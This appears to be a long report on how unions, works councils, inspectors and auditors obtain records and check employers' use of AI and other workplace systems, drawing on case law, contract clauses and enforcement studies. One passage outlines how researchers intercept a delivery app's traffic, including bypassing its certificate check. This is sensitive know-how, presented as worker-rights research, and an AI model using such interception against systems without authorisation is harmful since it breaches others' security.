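Many American unions have a right to documents and logs, even if their contract doesn't mention it. The National Labor Relations Act requires private employers to bargain with a union in good faith, which includes supplying information the union needs to enforce the contract.

The leading case is *NLRB v. Acme Industrial*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1967. The union had noticed machinery leaving the plant. Its contract restricted subcontracting that caused layoffs and gave some workers the right to follow equipment to another site, so the union asked where the machines were going and why. The company replied that it had broken no rule and didn't have to answer. The Court held that the company had to answer even though the union had not first proved a breach, because the information was probably relevant and would help the union decide which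 grievances were worth pursuing.

Suppose a warning letter at the call centre mentions errors in 50 of an agent's calls. The union could ask for the log entries about those calls. American labour law presumes that information about the union's own members is relevant. The union would have to explain why it also needs the vendor contract or the business case, and the letter would help it do so. A resource list from IATSE Local 729, a union of film and television workers, includes a sample AI information request by David Rosenfeld, with advice to edit it and focus it on the situation.

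If the employer refuses, the union can file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, which can order the employer to comply and ask a federal court to enforce the order. In Acme's case, about three years passed between the union's questions and the Supreme Court's decision. The call centre's transcripts are kept for 30 days, so a deadline in the contract is a useful addition to the statutory right. In its bargaining text *Union Rights* (2024), the University of Oregon's student workers' union (UOSW) asked for the information needed to administer the agreement, free of charge and within ten days.

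In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), the US Supreme Court limited a union's right to information from an employer. The power company had used aptitude tests to fill some better jobs, and none of the union's candidates had scored high enough. The union asked for the test questions, the answer sheets and each person's score. The company worried that leaked questions would ruin the tests, so it offered to show the questions and answer sheets to a psychologist chosen by the union, and to reveal the score of anyone who consented. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the National Labor Relations Board could not order the company to give the tests directly to the union, and that the company could lawfully ask for consent before releasing the scores.

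However, an employer cannot refuse a request just by calling the material confidential. The Board expects the employer to show a legitimate interest in secrecy and to offer a compromise, as Detroit Edison did.

The right can extend to an inspection. In 1985, the Board ordered Holyoke Water Power to let a union's industrial hygienist into its plant to measure noise, after weighing the company's property rights against the workers' need for proper representation. A federal appeals court upheld the order. A union could argue that a live test of an AI system is a similar measurement, because reading a manual doesn't reveal how the system answers.

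The Act doesn't cover state universities and other public employers, whose unions depend on other laws. It also doesn't help a vendor check on the Pentagon or a city check on Flock. The vendor and the city have to negotiate their rights of access, preferably before signing.

### What a German works council can demand

In Germany the employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces the assistant. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the two sides decide jointly on technical devices "designed to" monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets this to include any device capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Software that transcribes every call would clearly qualify.

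The council can make its agreement conditional on regular live tests and access to the log. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The council may therefore get less than it wanted, but the employer can't refuse to discuss the subject.

The council also has a legal duty to check that the employer follows laws and agreements, and the employer must give it the documents this requires. Before 2021, the council had to show that it needed an outside expert. Since then, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer pays, but the two sides still have to agree on the person, the task and the fee, and a labour court decides if they can't.

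These rights depend on the employer being able to monitor people with the tool. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT through private accounts. The employer couldn't see what staff typed, so the court found that there was no monitoring for the council to decide on. The call centre's employer might make the same argument about supervisors' private accounts, but it should be weaker there because the supervisors would be using the tool to assess other people.

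The council has less power over the promise about the specialists. When a company plans a major change that puts many jobs at risk, the council can force it to agree compensation for the people affected but can't veto the change. Nine unfilled vacancies would probably not count as a major change.

### Platform workers and personal data in the EU

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives similar rights to people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. According to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), platforms must tell workers how automated systems evaluate them, and must consult workers' representatives before changing those systems. Only a human may decide to suspend or fire someone. Article 13 also lets the representatives bring in an expert of their choice, at the platform's expense if the platform has more than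 250 workers in the country. This is more generous than the German rule, which requires agreement on the choice of expert.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 met the deadline: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (444, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had complied in part. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports unions' warnings that some other countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. Until a country writes the directive into its law, a courier there usually can't enforce it against a private company.

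The directive would not help the call centre's agents, who are ordinary employees. Germany had no plans to extend the rules beyond platform work when drafting its law in the spring, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026).

Every worker in the EU has a right under the General Data Protection Regulation to ask an employer for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The employer normally has a month to answer. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to logs in a case about the Finnish bank Pankki S. A former employee, who was also a customer, wanted to know who had looked at his customer data. The court held that he was entitled to the date and purpose of each consultation. He could get the names of the staff involved only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and the court would have to weigh their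 interests too.

If the call centre were in Lyon, agent 217 could therefore learn that somebody had opened 50 of the agent's transcripts on 12 March for "training". Agents can request this information without a union, but a union can help by pooling the answers. If supervisors have targeted ten of the 400 agents, and 60 agents chosen at random file requests, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of the ten is among the 60. However, the employer writes the replies, and they cover only the agents who asked.

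### What unions have negotiated

*Negotiating Tech* (Kresge 2025), an inventory from the Berkeley Labor Center, draws its examples from a review of over 500 American contracts. It doesn't include model wording, but several unions offer some. AFT's model language for colleges and universities includes a right to audit generative AI systems, but none of the clauses that the union's toolkit quotes from seven recent agreements contains such a right.

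The nearest provision is in the Heartland Faculty Association's 2025 agreement. A committee reviews proposed AI tools, and the college must disclose "all relevant information" when the committee asks, including vendor contracts and details of the data collected. At the call centre, such disclosure would show that the employer pays for a scoring feature, but not whether a supervisor had used it.

Other agreements set up much weaker joint committees. The one at Oregon State University has at least six members, drawn equally from each side and preferably with some knowledge of the technology, but it only has to meet once a year. At Miami University in Ohio, the committee may propose guidelines on AI tools, which the university "may" consider. It is useful for a committee to be able to get a manager to explain a tool in person, but its members can't test the explanation unless they can also demand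 documents or try the system.

*Protecting Worker Privacy Electronic Surveillance Contract Language*, a set of model clauses from the machinists' union (IAM), would give employees all the data collected on them but give the union only what it needs to represent them. This limit protects members' privacy from union officials, but it could also prevent the union from noticing if supervisors pull union activists' transcripts more often than other employees'.

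It is unclear how much a right to see their data helps workers. In the survey by Hertel-Fernandez, members with this right were more likely to feel they had a say over technology. However, they were no more likely to feel they understood the tracking tools, after accounting for other contract terms. The survey can't establish cause, but the result is plausible because timestamps mean little to someone who doesn't know what the software does with them. This is one reason to negotiate for an expert as well as the data.

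In October 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract with the hospital's first agreement on AI. It protects staffing ratios and the nurses' clinical judgment, according to *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026). The union represents about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners at the hospital, who can check the ratios by counting colleagues and patients on each shift. The protection of clinical judgment is harder to check, because finding out whether nurses are free to overrule AI recommendations requires knowing how often they do so and what happens to the nurses who do.

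### Why employers refuse

Some employers resist even having to notify the union. In Ontario, the public service union OPSEU wanted hospitals to notify it whenever they anticipated using AI. The dispute went to an arbitration board setting the terms of a new agreement for 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that the board rejected the proposal on 17 August 2026 and found that the existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI.

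The union did not win the clause, but it can cite the board's reasoning against the next hospital that claims the old article doesn't apply to AI. How much this helps depends on what triggers the old article. A clause written for new machines that eliminate jobs may not require notice of software that listens to calls but doesn't eliminate any jobs.

The staff union at the British Columbia Institute of Technology asked the employer to disclose any AI tools that track employees. Phan Nay reports that the union dropped this and its other AI proposals to avoid delaying the settlement. The institute, which considers AI too fast-moving for contract language, pointed to its own AI council, made up of various levels of its leadership. The council may well improve the institute's decisions, but it leaves management to check itself. The province's teachers asked for a committee to discuss AI, and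 their representative says the employer would not even discuss that.

Rapid change in AI systems is a poor reason to refuse access, because a right to test whatever system is running will still make sense when the model changes.

Employers can reasonably object that transcripts contain customers' addresses and payment problems, and that those customers never agreed to let a union official read them. The employer may also be forbidden by the vendor to let outsiders test the software. The employer can't grant a right it doesn't have, so the union should ask for an audit clause in the vendor contract before the employer signs or renews it.

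An expert who spends 40 hours a year on the call centre at $200 an hour would cost $8,000, or $20 per agent. That is modest for a centre of this size but would be a lot for an office of 15 people. Staff also have to find the files and answer the expert's questions. An employer that fears endless requests can reasonably ask for an annual limit on hours, with extra hours if the expert finds a breach.

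### Checking secrets without handing them over

Detroit Edison's offer of a psychologist is still a good model. At the call centre, an expert could read the vendor's code and instructions in the vendor's office, on a computer with no internet connection, and could not take copies away. The expert would report only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether this version can score an individual agent and which setting turns that on.

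If the parties to a sealed review ask only about scoring, an expert who finds a tool that ranks agents by tone of voice may have to keep quiet about it. The agreement should let the expert report any apparent breach, even one that nobody asked about.

In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on Dun & Bradstreet Austria's refusal to explain an automated credit assessment, which the company had justified by citing trade secrets. The ruling requires a company that claims trade secrets in such a case to show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person assessed may see.

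The union often doesn't need to see the log entries. It can write a query for the outside accountant, who already holds the list of agents' names, to run and return only a number. Suppose the union asks how many of the last quarter's 24 warnings came within two weeks of a request that involved reading more than 20 of the same agent's transcripts, and the accountant answers 15. In a typical two-week period, only ten of the 400 agents are the subject of such a request. If the requests were unrelated to the warnings, the union would expect fewer than one of the 24 warnings to follow one.

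The union has learned this without seeing any transcripts or names. It hasn't proved a breach, because a struggling agent may get both extra training and a warning. But 15 warnings are too many to ignore, and the union can now ask for the files behind them.

Queries that are harmless on their own can reveal a confidential figure when combined. If the union asks for the total for all 20 supervisors and then for 19 of them, it can subtract to get the last one's figure, as with the team averages. The accountant therefore has to compare each new query with the earlier ones.

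The call centre's agreement could put these rights together as follows:

> The employer will answer written requests for information within ten days. An expert whom both sides accept may test the assistant through an ordinary supervisor's account, examine any software that processes calls, and interview staff in private. Two visits a year may be unannounced. The expert will keep customers' data and the vendor's secrets confidential but will report every apparent breach to both sides. The employer will pay for up to 40 hours a year and will not buy software whose vendor forbids these checks.

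### Evidence the employer did not agree to give

Workers can notice problems with a system even when they have no right to inspect it. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Individual workers knew only about their own deactivations, so it took a survey to show how often the system was wrong. The figures rely on workers' own accounts, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

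The call centre's union could collect warning letters in the same way. If nine letters from three supervisors all contain the phrase "failed to demonstrate active listening", software may have written them, or the human resources department may have a template, which the union can ask to see.

Outsiders can also examine an app. The best-known case is that of Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined it €2.6 million, partly because it had not properly told riders how its rating system worked. The authority opened a second case after press reports that Glovo had sent a deactivation message to a rider who had just died in a crash. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million and ordered changes to a system that managed more than 35,000 riders. It found that the company had shared riders' locations with other companies even when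 the riders weren't working.

Reversing.works, a group that takes apart workplace apps on behalf of workers, had already reported on the same app in 2023 with the European Trade Union Institute. It too found that the app sent riders' location to third parties outside working hours. An analysis of this kind goes roughly like this:

1. The researcher installs the app on a phone and routes the phone's traffic through a computer.
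2. The traffic is encrypted, so the researcher adds a certificate to the phone that lets the computer decrypt it.
3. Many apps reject unfamiliar certificates, in which case the researcher modifies the app to skip that check.
4. The researcher uses the app as a rider would, then logs off and leaves the phone alone.
5. The computer records what the app sends, to whom and when, and the researcher compares this with what the company has told its workers.

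If an app sends a rider's location to an advertising company at midnight, the company that runs the app can hardly defend itself by arguing that nobody understands the algorithm. But a researcher who analyses the app sees only the data that enters and leaves the phone, and so cannot detect a rider's score that the company calculates on its own servers and never sends to the app. A regulator can demand records of that score or enter the company's premises, so app analysis is most useful for giving a regulator a reason to investigate.

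This method would reveal little at the call centre because the supervisors' requests never pass through the agents' computers. An agent who intercepted traffic on a work computer would probably also break the employer's security rules. The method would work better on a scheduling app that the employer asks agents to install on their own phones.

The union may need a whistleblower, such as the technician who installed a scoring tool, to learn what happens inside the employer's systems. Microsoft found the evidence in its own records only after journalists had learned from leaked documents where to look.

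The law protects whistleblowers unevenly. An EU directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, including data protection law, but not people who report only that an employer broke a promise to a union. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who discuss their working conditions with a union, but it excludes supervisors, who are most likely to have seen the AI system's scores. Any whistleblower protection in the union's agreement should therefore cover supervisors too.

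A union can use what a whistleblower tells it without publishing it. Once it knows the program's name, it can ask the employer for the invoice. The employer may then ask why the invoice is relevant, and the union will need an answer that doesn't identify the whistleblower, who may be the only technician who knew about the program.

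## Why public labour inspectors miss violations

State labour inspectors can protect a whistleblower more easily than a union can. The *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce*, adopted in 1947 by the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour, requires inspectors to keep the source of a complaint absolutely confidential and forbids them from even hinting to the employer that there was one. Under Article 12, inspectors may enter a workplace at any hour without notice. Once inside, they can examine records and question people.

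All EU countries have ratified the convention, but the United States has not, and since a 1978 Supreme Court ruling American employers can require a safety inspector to get a warrant. American inspectors also enforce laws, not private agreements, so they would not enforce the one between the call centre and its union. But inspectors have checked employers for far longer than anyone has checked AI, with stronger powers than most unions or vendors will ever negotiate, and they still miss many violations.

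### Who gets a visit

Inspectorates plan some of their visits and make others in response to complaints or accidents, as the ILO's *Strategies and practice for labour inspection* (2006) describes. Planned visits can reach workplaces where nobody dares to complain. They also protect people who complain, because if inspectors come only after a complaint, the employer knows that somebody talked, however discreet the inspector is.

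Complaints are a poor guide to where violations occur, because the workers who most need an inspector are often the least likely to complain. The ILO's *Effective enforcement of labour standards* (2026) lists cost, complex procedures, language difficulties and fear of retaliation among the barriers. These are often worse for migrants, especially when their right to stay depends on a single employer. In 2005, David Weil and Amanda Pyles compared complaints to the US Labor Department with estimated violations and found that many industries with a lot of violations produced few complaints.

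Workers also can't complain about a violation they don't know about. An underpaid worker can compare a payslip with the hours worked, but a call-centre agent whom software has secretly ranked 390th out of 400 may notice only that someone else got the promotion.

### Twenty-four seconds per worker

The convention requires a "sufficient number" of inspectors without giving a figure. In 2006 the ILO used benchmarks of one inspector per 10,000 workers in industrial market economies, per 15,000 in industrialising economies, per 20,000 in transition economies and per 40,000 in less developed countries. The ILO now says such a ratio should not be used as a benchmark, because the number of inspectors a country needs depends on more than the number of workers.

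The Wage and Hour Division of the US Labor Department, which enforces federal law on minimum wages, overtime and child labour, had 611 investigators in mid-May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Wage Division Investigative Ranks Hit 52-Year Low Under Trump* (2025) reports that they were responsible for 11 million workplaces and 165 million workers. Each investigator therefore covered 270,000 workers, 27 times as many as the ILO's old benchmark allowed. This slightly overstates the shortfall, since safety inspectors and state agencies do some of the work, but counting them would not close it.

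The number of investigators peaked at 1,232 in 1978, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). It has declined since then, but it rose from 731 in 2008 to 1,035 in 2010, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Number of federal wage and hour investigators is at a historic low* (2025), so a government that wants more investigators can hire them fairly quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Wage-Hour Penalties Surge by Millions as DOL Closes Fewer Cases* suggests the number may have fallen below 611 after further layoffs.

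If each investigator works 1,800 hours a year and spends them all on cases, that is about 24 seconds a year for each American worker. The call centre's agreement provides 40 hours of an expert's time, which is six minutes per agent, or 15 times as much.

### When the employer is hard to find

Suppose a hotel hires a cleaning company, which hires a smaller company, which hires the cleaners. An inspector who finds that the cleaners are underpaid may struggle to work out who employs them, because the hotel sets the price and the standard of cleaning but the smaller company issues the payslips. If the inspector fines the smaller company, its owner can close it and open another under a new name, and the hotel's price will still be too low to pay the cleaners properly.

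The call centre could hide a breach in the same way. The employer might send recordings to an outside firm that assesses "call quality", and the firm might score each agent with its own software. The assistant's log would show no breach, and a visitor to the call centre would find no scoring program. The agreement should therefore cover anything a contractor does with the calls on the employer's behalf and require the employer to obtain the contractor's records for the union.

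### The arithmetic of deterrence

Since inspectors can't visit everyone, they rely on employers being afraid of a visit. In the simplest model, an employer that gains an amount *G* from a breach will be deterred only if

chance of inspection × chance of detection × penalty > *G*

Suppose a breach is worth $50,000 to an employer, who has a 1% chance of being inspected, and the inspector has a 50% chance of finding the breach. The employer then has a 0.5% chance of getting caught, so the penalty would have to exceed $10 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain.

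Actual fines are far below that. According to Bloomberg Law's *Wage Division Reports Banner Year for Fines, Record Low Actions* (2023), the Wage and Hour Division concluded 20,215 compliance actions in the 2023 fiscal year and imposed $25.8 million in fines, its highest total in a decade. That is under $1,300 per action, or about $2.35 for each of the 11 million workplaces. Employers that break the law are more likely to be investigated, but even if all the fines fell on a tenth of workplaces, they would average only about $23 per workplace.

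The division also recovered $212.3 million in back wages. The money matters a great deal to the workers, but recovering it is a weak deterrent. An employer has little to lose by waiting to be caught if the most it will have to pay is what it already owed.

Raising the penalty to $10 million would not work well either. A small company would go bankrupt before paying it, and few judges would approve such a fine for a $50,000 breach. Raising the chance of getting caught is more practical. With an inspection every ten years on average and a 90% chance of detection, the penalty needs to exceed only about $556,000.

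The formula leaves out a lot. If employers thought only about fines, hardly any would obey a law that costs them $2.35 a year to break, yet most pay at least the minimum wage. Some believe in the rule, and others follow it out of habit because their payroll software calculates overtime. Employers may also worry about their reputation with customers and staff. And the person who gains from a breach is often not the one who pays for it. A supervisor who uses transcripts to get rid of a disliked agent gets what they want, while the company pays the fine.

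### What a random inspection achieves

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces. But between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected some randomly chosen workplaces in hazardous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have picked but didn't. Levine (2012), testifying to Congress under the same title, reported that the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, and that the decline lasted at least five years. The study found no harm to jobs, wages or sales.

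The researchers used workers' compensation claims rather than the injury logs that employers have to keep, because an inspection doesn't change anyone's reasons for filing a claim. Inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order the employer to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise while real ones fall. In the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled after the federal safety agency, OSHA, fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. Similarly, if the call centre union's first audit makes the employer log requests that used to go unrecorded, the number of logged breaches may rise even though supervisors are behaving better.

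The same three researchers later studied 13,251 workplaces in OSHA's lottery for inspections between 2001 and 2010 and found a smaller effect. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded the work, reports that inspected workplaces had about 4% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this large about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. The effect may be smaller than in the earlier study partly because OSHA inspected 24% of the comparison group within the next three years. At $3,400 per inspection, preventing one serious injury cost OSHA about $4,250, which still seems cheap.

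It isn't clear how much of this came from fear of fines. Levine mentions other possible reasons, including the information an inspector provides and a greater awareness of safety after the visit. A union's expert might likewise prevent some breaches just by explaining the agreement to supervisors who have never read it.

### What a press release achieves

In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about employers it fined at least $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions). Employers fined just above the cutoff were probably not much worse than those fined just below it, but they were much more likely to appear in the local news. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to study how publicity affected other employers.

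After a press release, other workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). A typical OSHA inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same workplace. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release. Johnson's slides on *Regulation by Shaming* (2022) show weaker effects further away, up to 50 kilometres.

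Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were mainly trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The effect was much larger where unions were strong, and the American Economic Association reports no improvement where unions were weak. The news may also have made employers think a fine was more likely, which would fit the formula.

This is encouraging for the call centre, which has a union by definition. The union should make sure that the expert's duty of confidentiality still allows the union to publish that a breach occurred, without customers' data or agents' names. Publicity also worked against Flock, after reporters and residents published what they found in the search logs. But in both cases somebody had to discover the violation before anyone could publicise it.

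### Choosing targets and getting help

Weil, who ran the Wage and Hour Division from 2014 to 2017, argues for *strategic enforcement*. An agency with few investigators should choose industries with many violations, whether or not workers there complain, and put pressure on the companies at the top that set prices and standards for everyone below them. American law helps by letting the Labor Department ask a court to stop the shipment of "hot goods", meaning goods made in violation of wage law. A clothing brand whose dresses are stuck in a warehouse can lose far more than the sewing contractor would have paid in fines, so it has a reason to check its contractors.

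In AI, the company at the top is often the vendor. If 200 call centres use the same assistant, checking each one could take unions years. They could instead persuade the vendor to ship the assistant with agent scoring turned off and to record every time a call centre turns scoring on. The vendor would need a reason to agree, such as a large customer whose union contract requires it.

Inspectors can also get help from workers' organisations. The ILO says that active unions monitor workplaces from the inside, which reduces the work left to understaffed inspectorates. Janice Fine of Rutgers University has written about California's Maintenance Cooperation Trust Fund, a watchdog set up by the janitors' union and unionised cleaning companies. Its investigators talk to cleaners during night shifts, when few officials are around, and bring cases to the state. Cleaners are more likely to trust them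 than a government inspector, but only the state can order an employer to pay.

Matthew Amengual found a similar division of labour in Argentina, where some inspectors who lacked staff and vehicles could still enforce the law with help from unions. The help was uneven, so workers without a well-connected union could be left out. Employers may also object that an inspector who arrives in a union's car is not impartial. The usual answer is that the union may supply information, but the inspector decides whether there was a violation.

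### New York City's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, gave inspectors one of their first chances to check employers' use of algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must notify the candidates, have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and publish a summary of the results, but the law does not require the tool to pass the test.

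*Null Compliance* (2024), a study led from Cornell University, sent 155 students to check 391 employers for the bias audits and notices required by New York City's law on automated hiring tools. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can run identical software and only one may need an audit, depending on how each describes its own decisions. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

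Nearly all the published audits showed the less favoured groups doing at least 80% as well as the most favoured, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. Most hiring tools may be fair, but an employer with a bad result also has a good reason not to publish it. The study puts the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement ineffective. The auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to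 complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department detected about 6% of the violations in the companies it reviewed. At that rate, the penalty would have to be $850,000 to deter an employer from a violation that gains it $50,000, even if the employer was certain to be reviewed. The department had chosen these companies from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the review could not catch employers that had published none.

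In June 2025, the department's commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But the Comptroller found that the department had made little use of the city technology office that was supposed to help it. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller found that it had this power but rarely used it.

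Mayuga also testified that the department had not received many complaints. After the audit, the department said there was no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, such as tracking complaints properly and asking employers to demonstrate their tools, but refused to study why there were so few complaints or to set up ways of finding violations without relying on complaints. This refusal is hard to defend because the number of complaints reveals very little about how employers behave. Rejected candidates seldom know that software scored them, and most people who tried to complain by phone would apparently have reached the wrong agency. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, likewise warn employers that violations often come to light only through structured reviews.

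WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained more money and staff, a new division for research and analytics, and a new commissioner who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decisions are among the department's early priorities. With these resources, it could find more violations in published audits, but it would still have to look inside companies to find the tools that employers have decided are not covered.

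### California's law on warehouse quotas

California's warehouse quota law, in force since 2022, deals with software that tracks how fast people work. Large warehouse operators must give each worker a written description of any quota and the possible consequences of missing it. They may not set quotas that prevent people from taking meal or toilet breaks. Workers can ask for the data on their own speed. If a warehouse's injury rate is at least 1.5 times the industry average, the state's Labor Commissioner must consider an investigation, so inspectors can find out about a quota that nobody has complained about.

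In June 2024 the Labor Commissioner announced penalties of $5.9 million against Amazon for 59,017 alleged violations at two warehouses, in Moreno Valley and Redlands. The Warehouse Worker Resource Center, a workers' group, had helped with the investigation. The commissioner said that Amazon had failed to give workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon replied that it had no fixed quotas and assessed people over time and against their colleagues. It appealed, so the commissioner's findings were not final.

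As in New York, the employer argued that the rule did not apply to its system. Suppose a warehouse warns the slowest 5% of its workers each week. It has no fixed number to put in a notice, since the speed a worker needs depends on everyone else's, but the workers are under at least as much pressure as they would be with a fixed quota. In California, however, the state had investigated and rejected the employer's description of its system. The inspectors' task was also fairly simple, because they only had to show that the software produced something that counted as a quota and that workers had no written description of it, not that the software was unfair.

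The $5.9 million penalty comes to about $100 per violation. Amazon made a profit of roughly $59 billion in 2024, so it earned the amount of the penalty in a little under an hour. The fine alone was unlikely to deter the company, though the publicity may have mattered more.

### Inspecting a log from a distance

A shortage of inspectors is less of a problem for limits on AI, as long as the system keeps a log. The union's reviewer can check the log every month without travelling to the call centre, arriving unannounced or waiting for a complaint. With the 95% chance of detection from the earlier sampling example, a penalty of about $53,000 is enough to outweigh a $50,000 gain, compared with $10 million when inspections are rare.

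Access to records is not enough to catch violations. In New York, the department's reviewers could read the audits of all 32 companies and still missed most of what the Comptroller's auditors found. A union official who has never seen a usage log could miss just as much, which is another reason for unions to share an expert.

AI use that never reaches the log is harder for a union to detect than an injury is for a safety inspector. An injured worker knows about the injury, and it usually leads to a medical bill or a compensation claim that the employer doesn't control. If a supervisor pastes transcripts into a private chatbot to draft a warning letter, the worker sees only the letter, which looks the same as one the supervisor wrote alone. Because the chance of detection is close to zero, no realistic penalty will deter this.

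Some people harmed by a breach of the promise about the billing-dispute specialists won't know about it. A specialist who loses a job to the assistant will probably complain, and so will the union. But when the employer left nine posts empty, the people it would have hired never found out, so they couldn't complain.

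## Why private factory audits failed, and which reforms worked

Where public inspectors are scarce, clothing brands and retailers rely on private ones. The brand writes a code of conduct that its suppliers must accept, covering matters such as wages, working hours and fire exits. An auditing firm then sends a small team to the factory for a few days. The auditors walk through the building, read the records, interview some workers and write a report. Some schemes also issue a certificate, valid for six months to three years. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) reports that the auditing industry puts its own revenue at more than $300 million a year.

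The factory is in the same position as the call centre's employer, and the brand is in the same position as the union. But the factory often pays the auditor. Human Rights Watch cites a study in which one supplier to 70 brands had to pay for the audits itself in nearly half the cases. An audit cost between $645 and $3,700, which pays for little investigation. By contrast, one in-depth investigation of an Asian manufacturer took 100 staff days and found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers.

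### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed about 260 people. Locked exits and barred windows trapped some of them. Three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified that the factory met SA8000, a workplace standard that covers health and safety.

Walsh and Greenhouse investigated the certificate for the New York Times in *The Human Price* (2012). Nobody from RINA had visited the factory, according to *Safety Last*, Pakistan Today's reprint of their article. RINA left the inspection to a Pakistani firm, RI&CA, whose inspections led to 118 SA8000 certificates between 2007 and 2012. A larger competitor had awarded 46 in Pakistan over a period twice as long. The government subsidised these inspections by up to 400,000 rupees (about $4,100), but paid the full amount only if the factory got its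 certificate.

RI&CA inspected the factory between 25 June and 5 July. That July, an inspector working for a European clothing company found a locked fire exit there, as he had in 2010 and 2011. Auditing firms don't normally publish their reports, so workers and other buyers could not easily learn what he had found.

RINA (2018) says that it can't release the audit report for legal reasons, but maintains that the factory complied with the standard during the audit and that conditions changed in the two months before the fire. The July visit makes this defence hard to believe. Just Style's *Auditing firm RINA defends actions over fatal Ali Enterprises fire* also reports an allegation that the auditors missed an illegally built floor, which is unlikely to have appeared in two months. But RINA may be right about some of what its auditors saw. A worker quoted by Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour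 rights network, said that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came.

According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286*, the organisation behind SA8000 noted in its own report on the fire that the auditors had missed falsified documents and had been unable to enter parts of the factory. If auditors cannot enter part of a factory, that is a very good reason not to certify it.

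More people would have escaped if the exits had been open, however the fire started. Nobody has established the cause. Two political party workers were sentenced to death for arson, but Pakistan's Supreme Court acquitted them in June, giving them the benefit of the doubt (The Express Tribune, *Top court acquits two MQM workers*, 2026). In October the court dismissed the government's request to review the acquittals (Express News, *سانحہ بلدیہ ٹاؤن؛ ملزمان کی بریت کیخلاف حکومت کی نظرثانی کی درخواست*, 2026).

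RINA has lost little over the certificate. An Italian government office that handles complaints against multinationals proposed that RINA pay $400,000 to those affected, or about $1,500 for each death. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that RINA refused to sign. ECCHR is a legal group that works with the families. Its *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan* argues that certificates create a lot of trust at almost no legal risk to the companies that issue them.

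Audits failed in a different way at Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed five clothing factories. The building collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. The German company TÜV Rheinland had carried out social audits on one floor in June 2012. After the disaster, the company said the audit system it used did not cover fire and building safety (Human Rights Watch, 2018). TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* reports that a German government office later cleared the company of joint responsibility, noting that the audit did not cover the building's structure.

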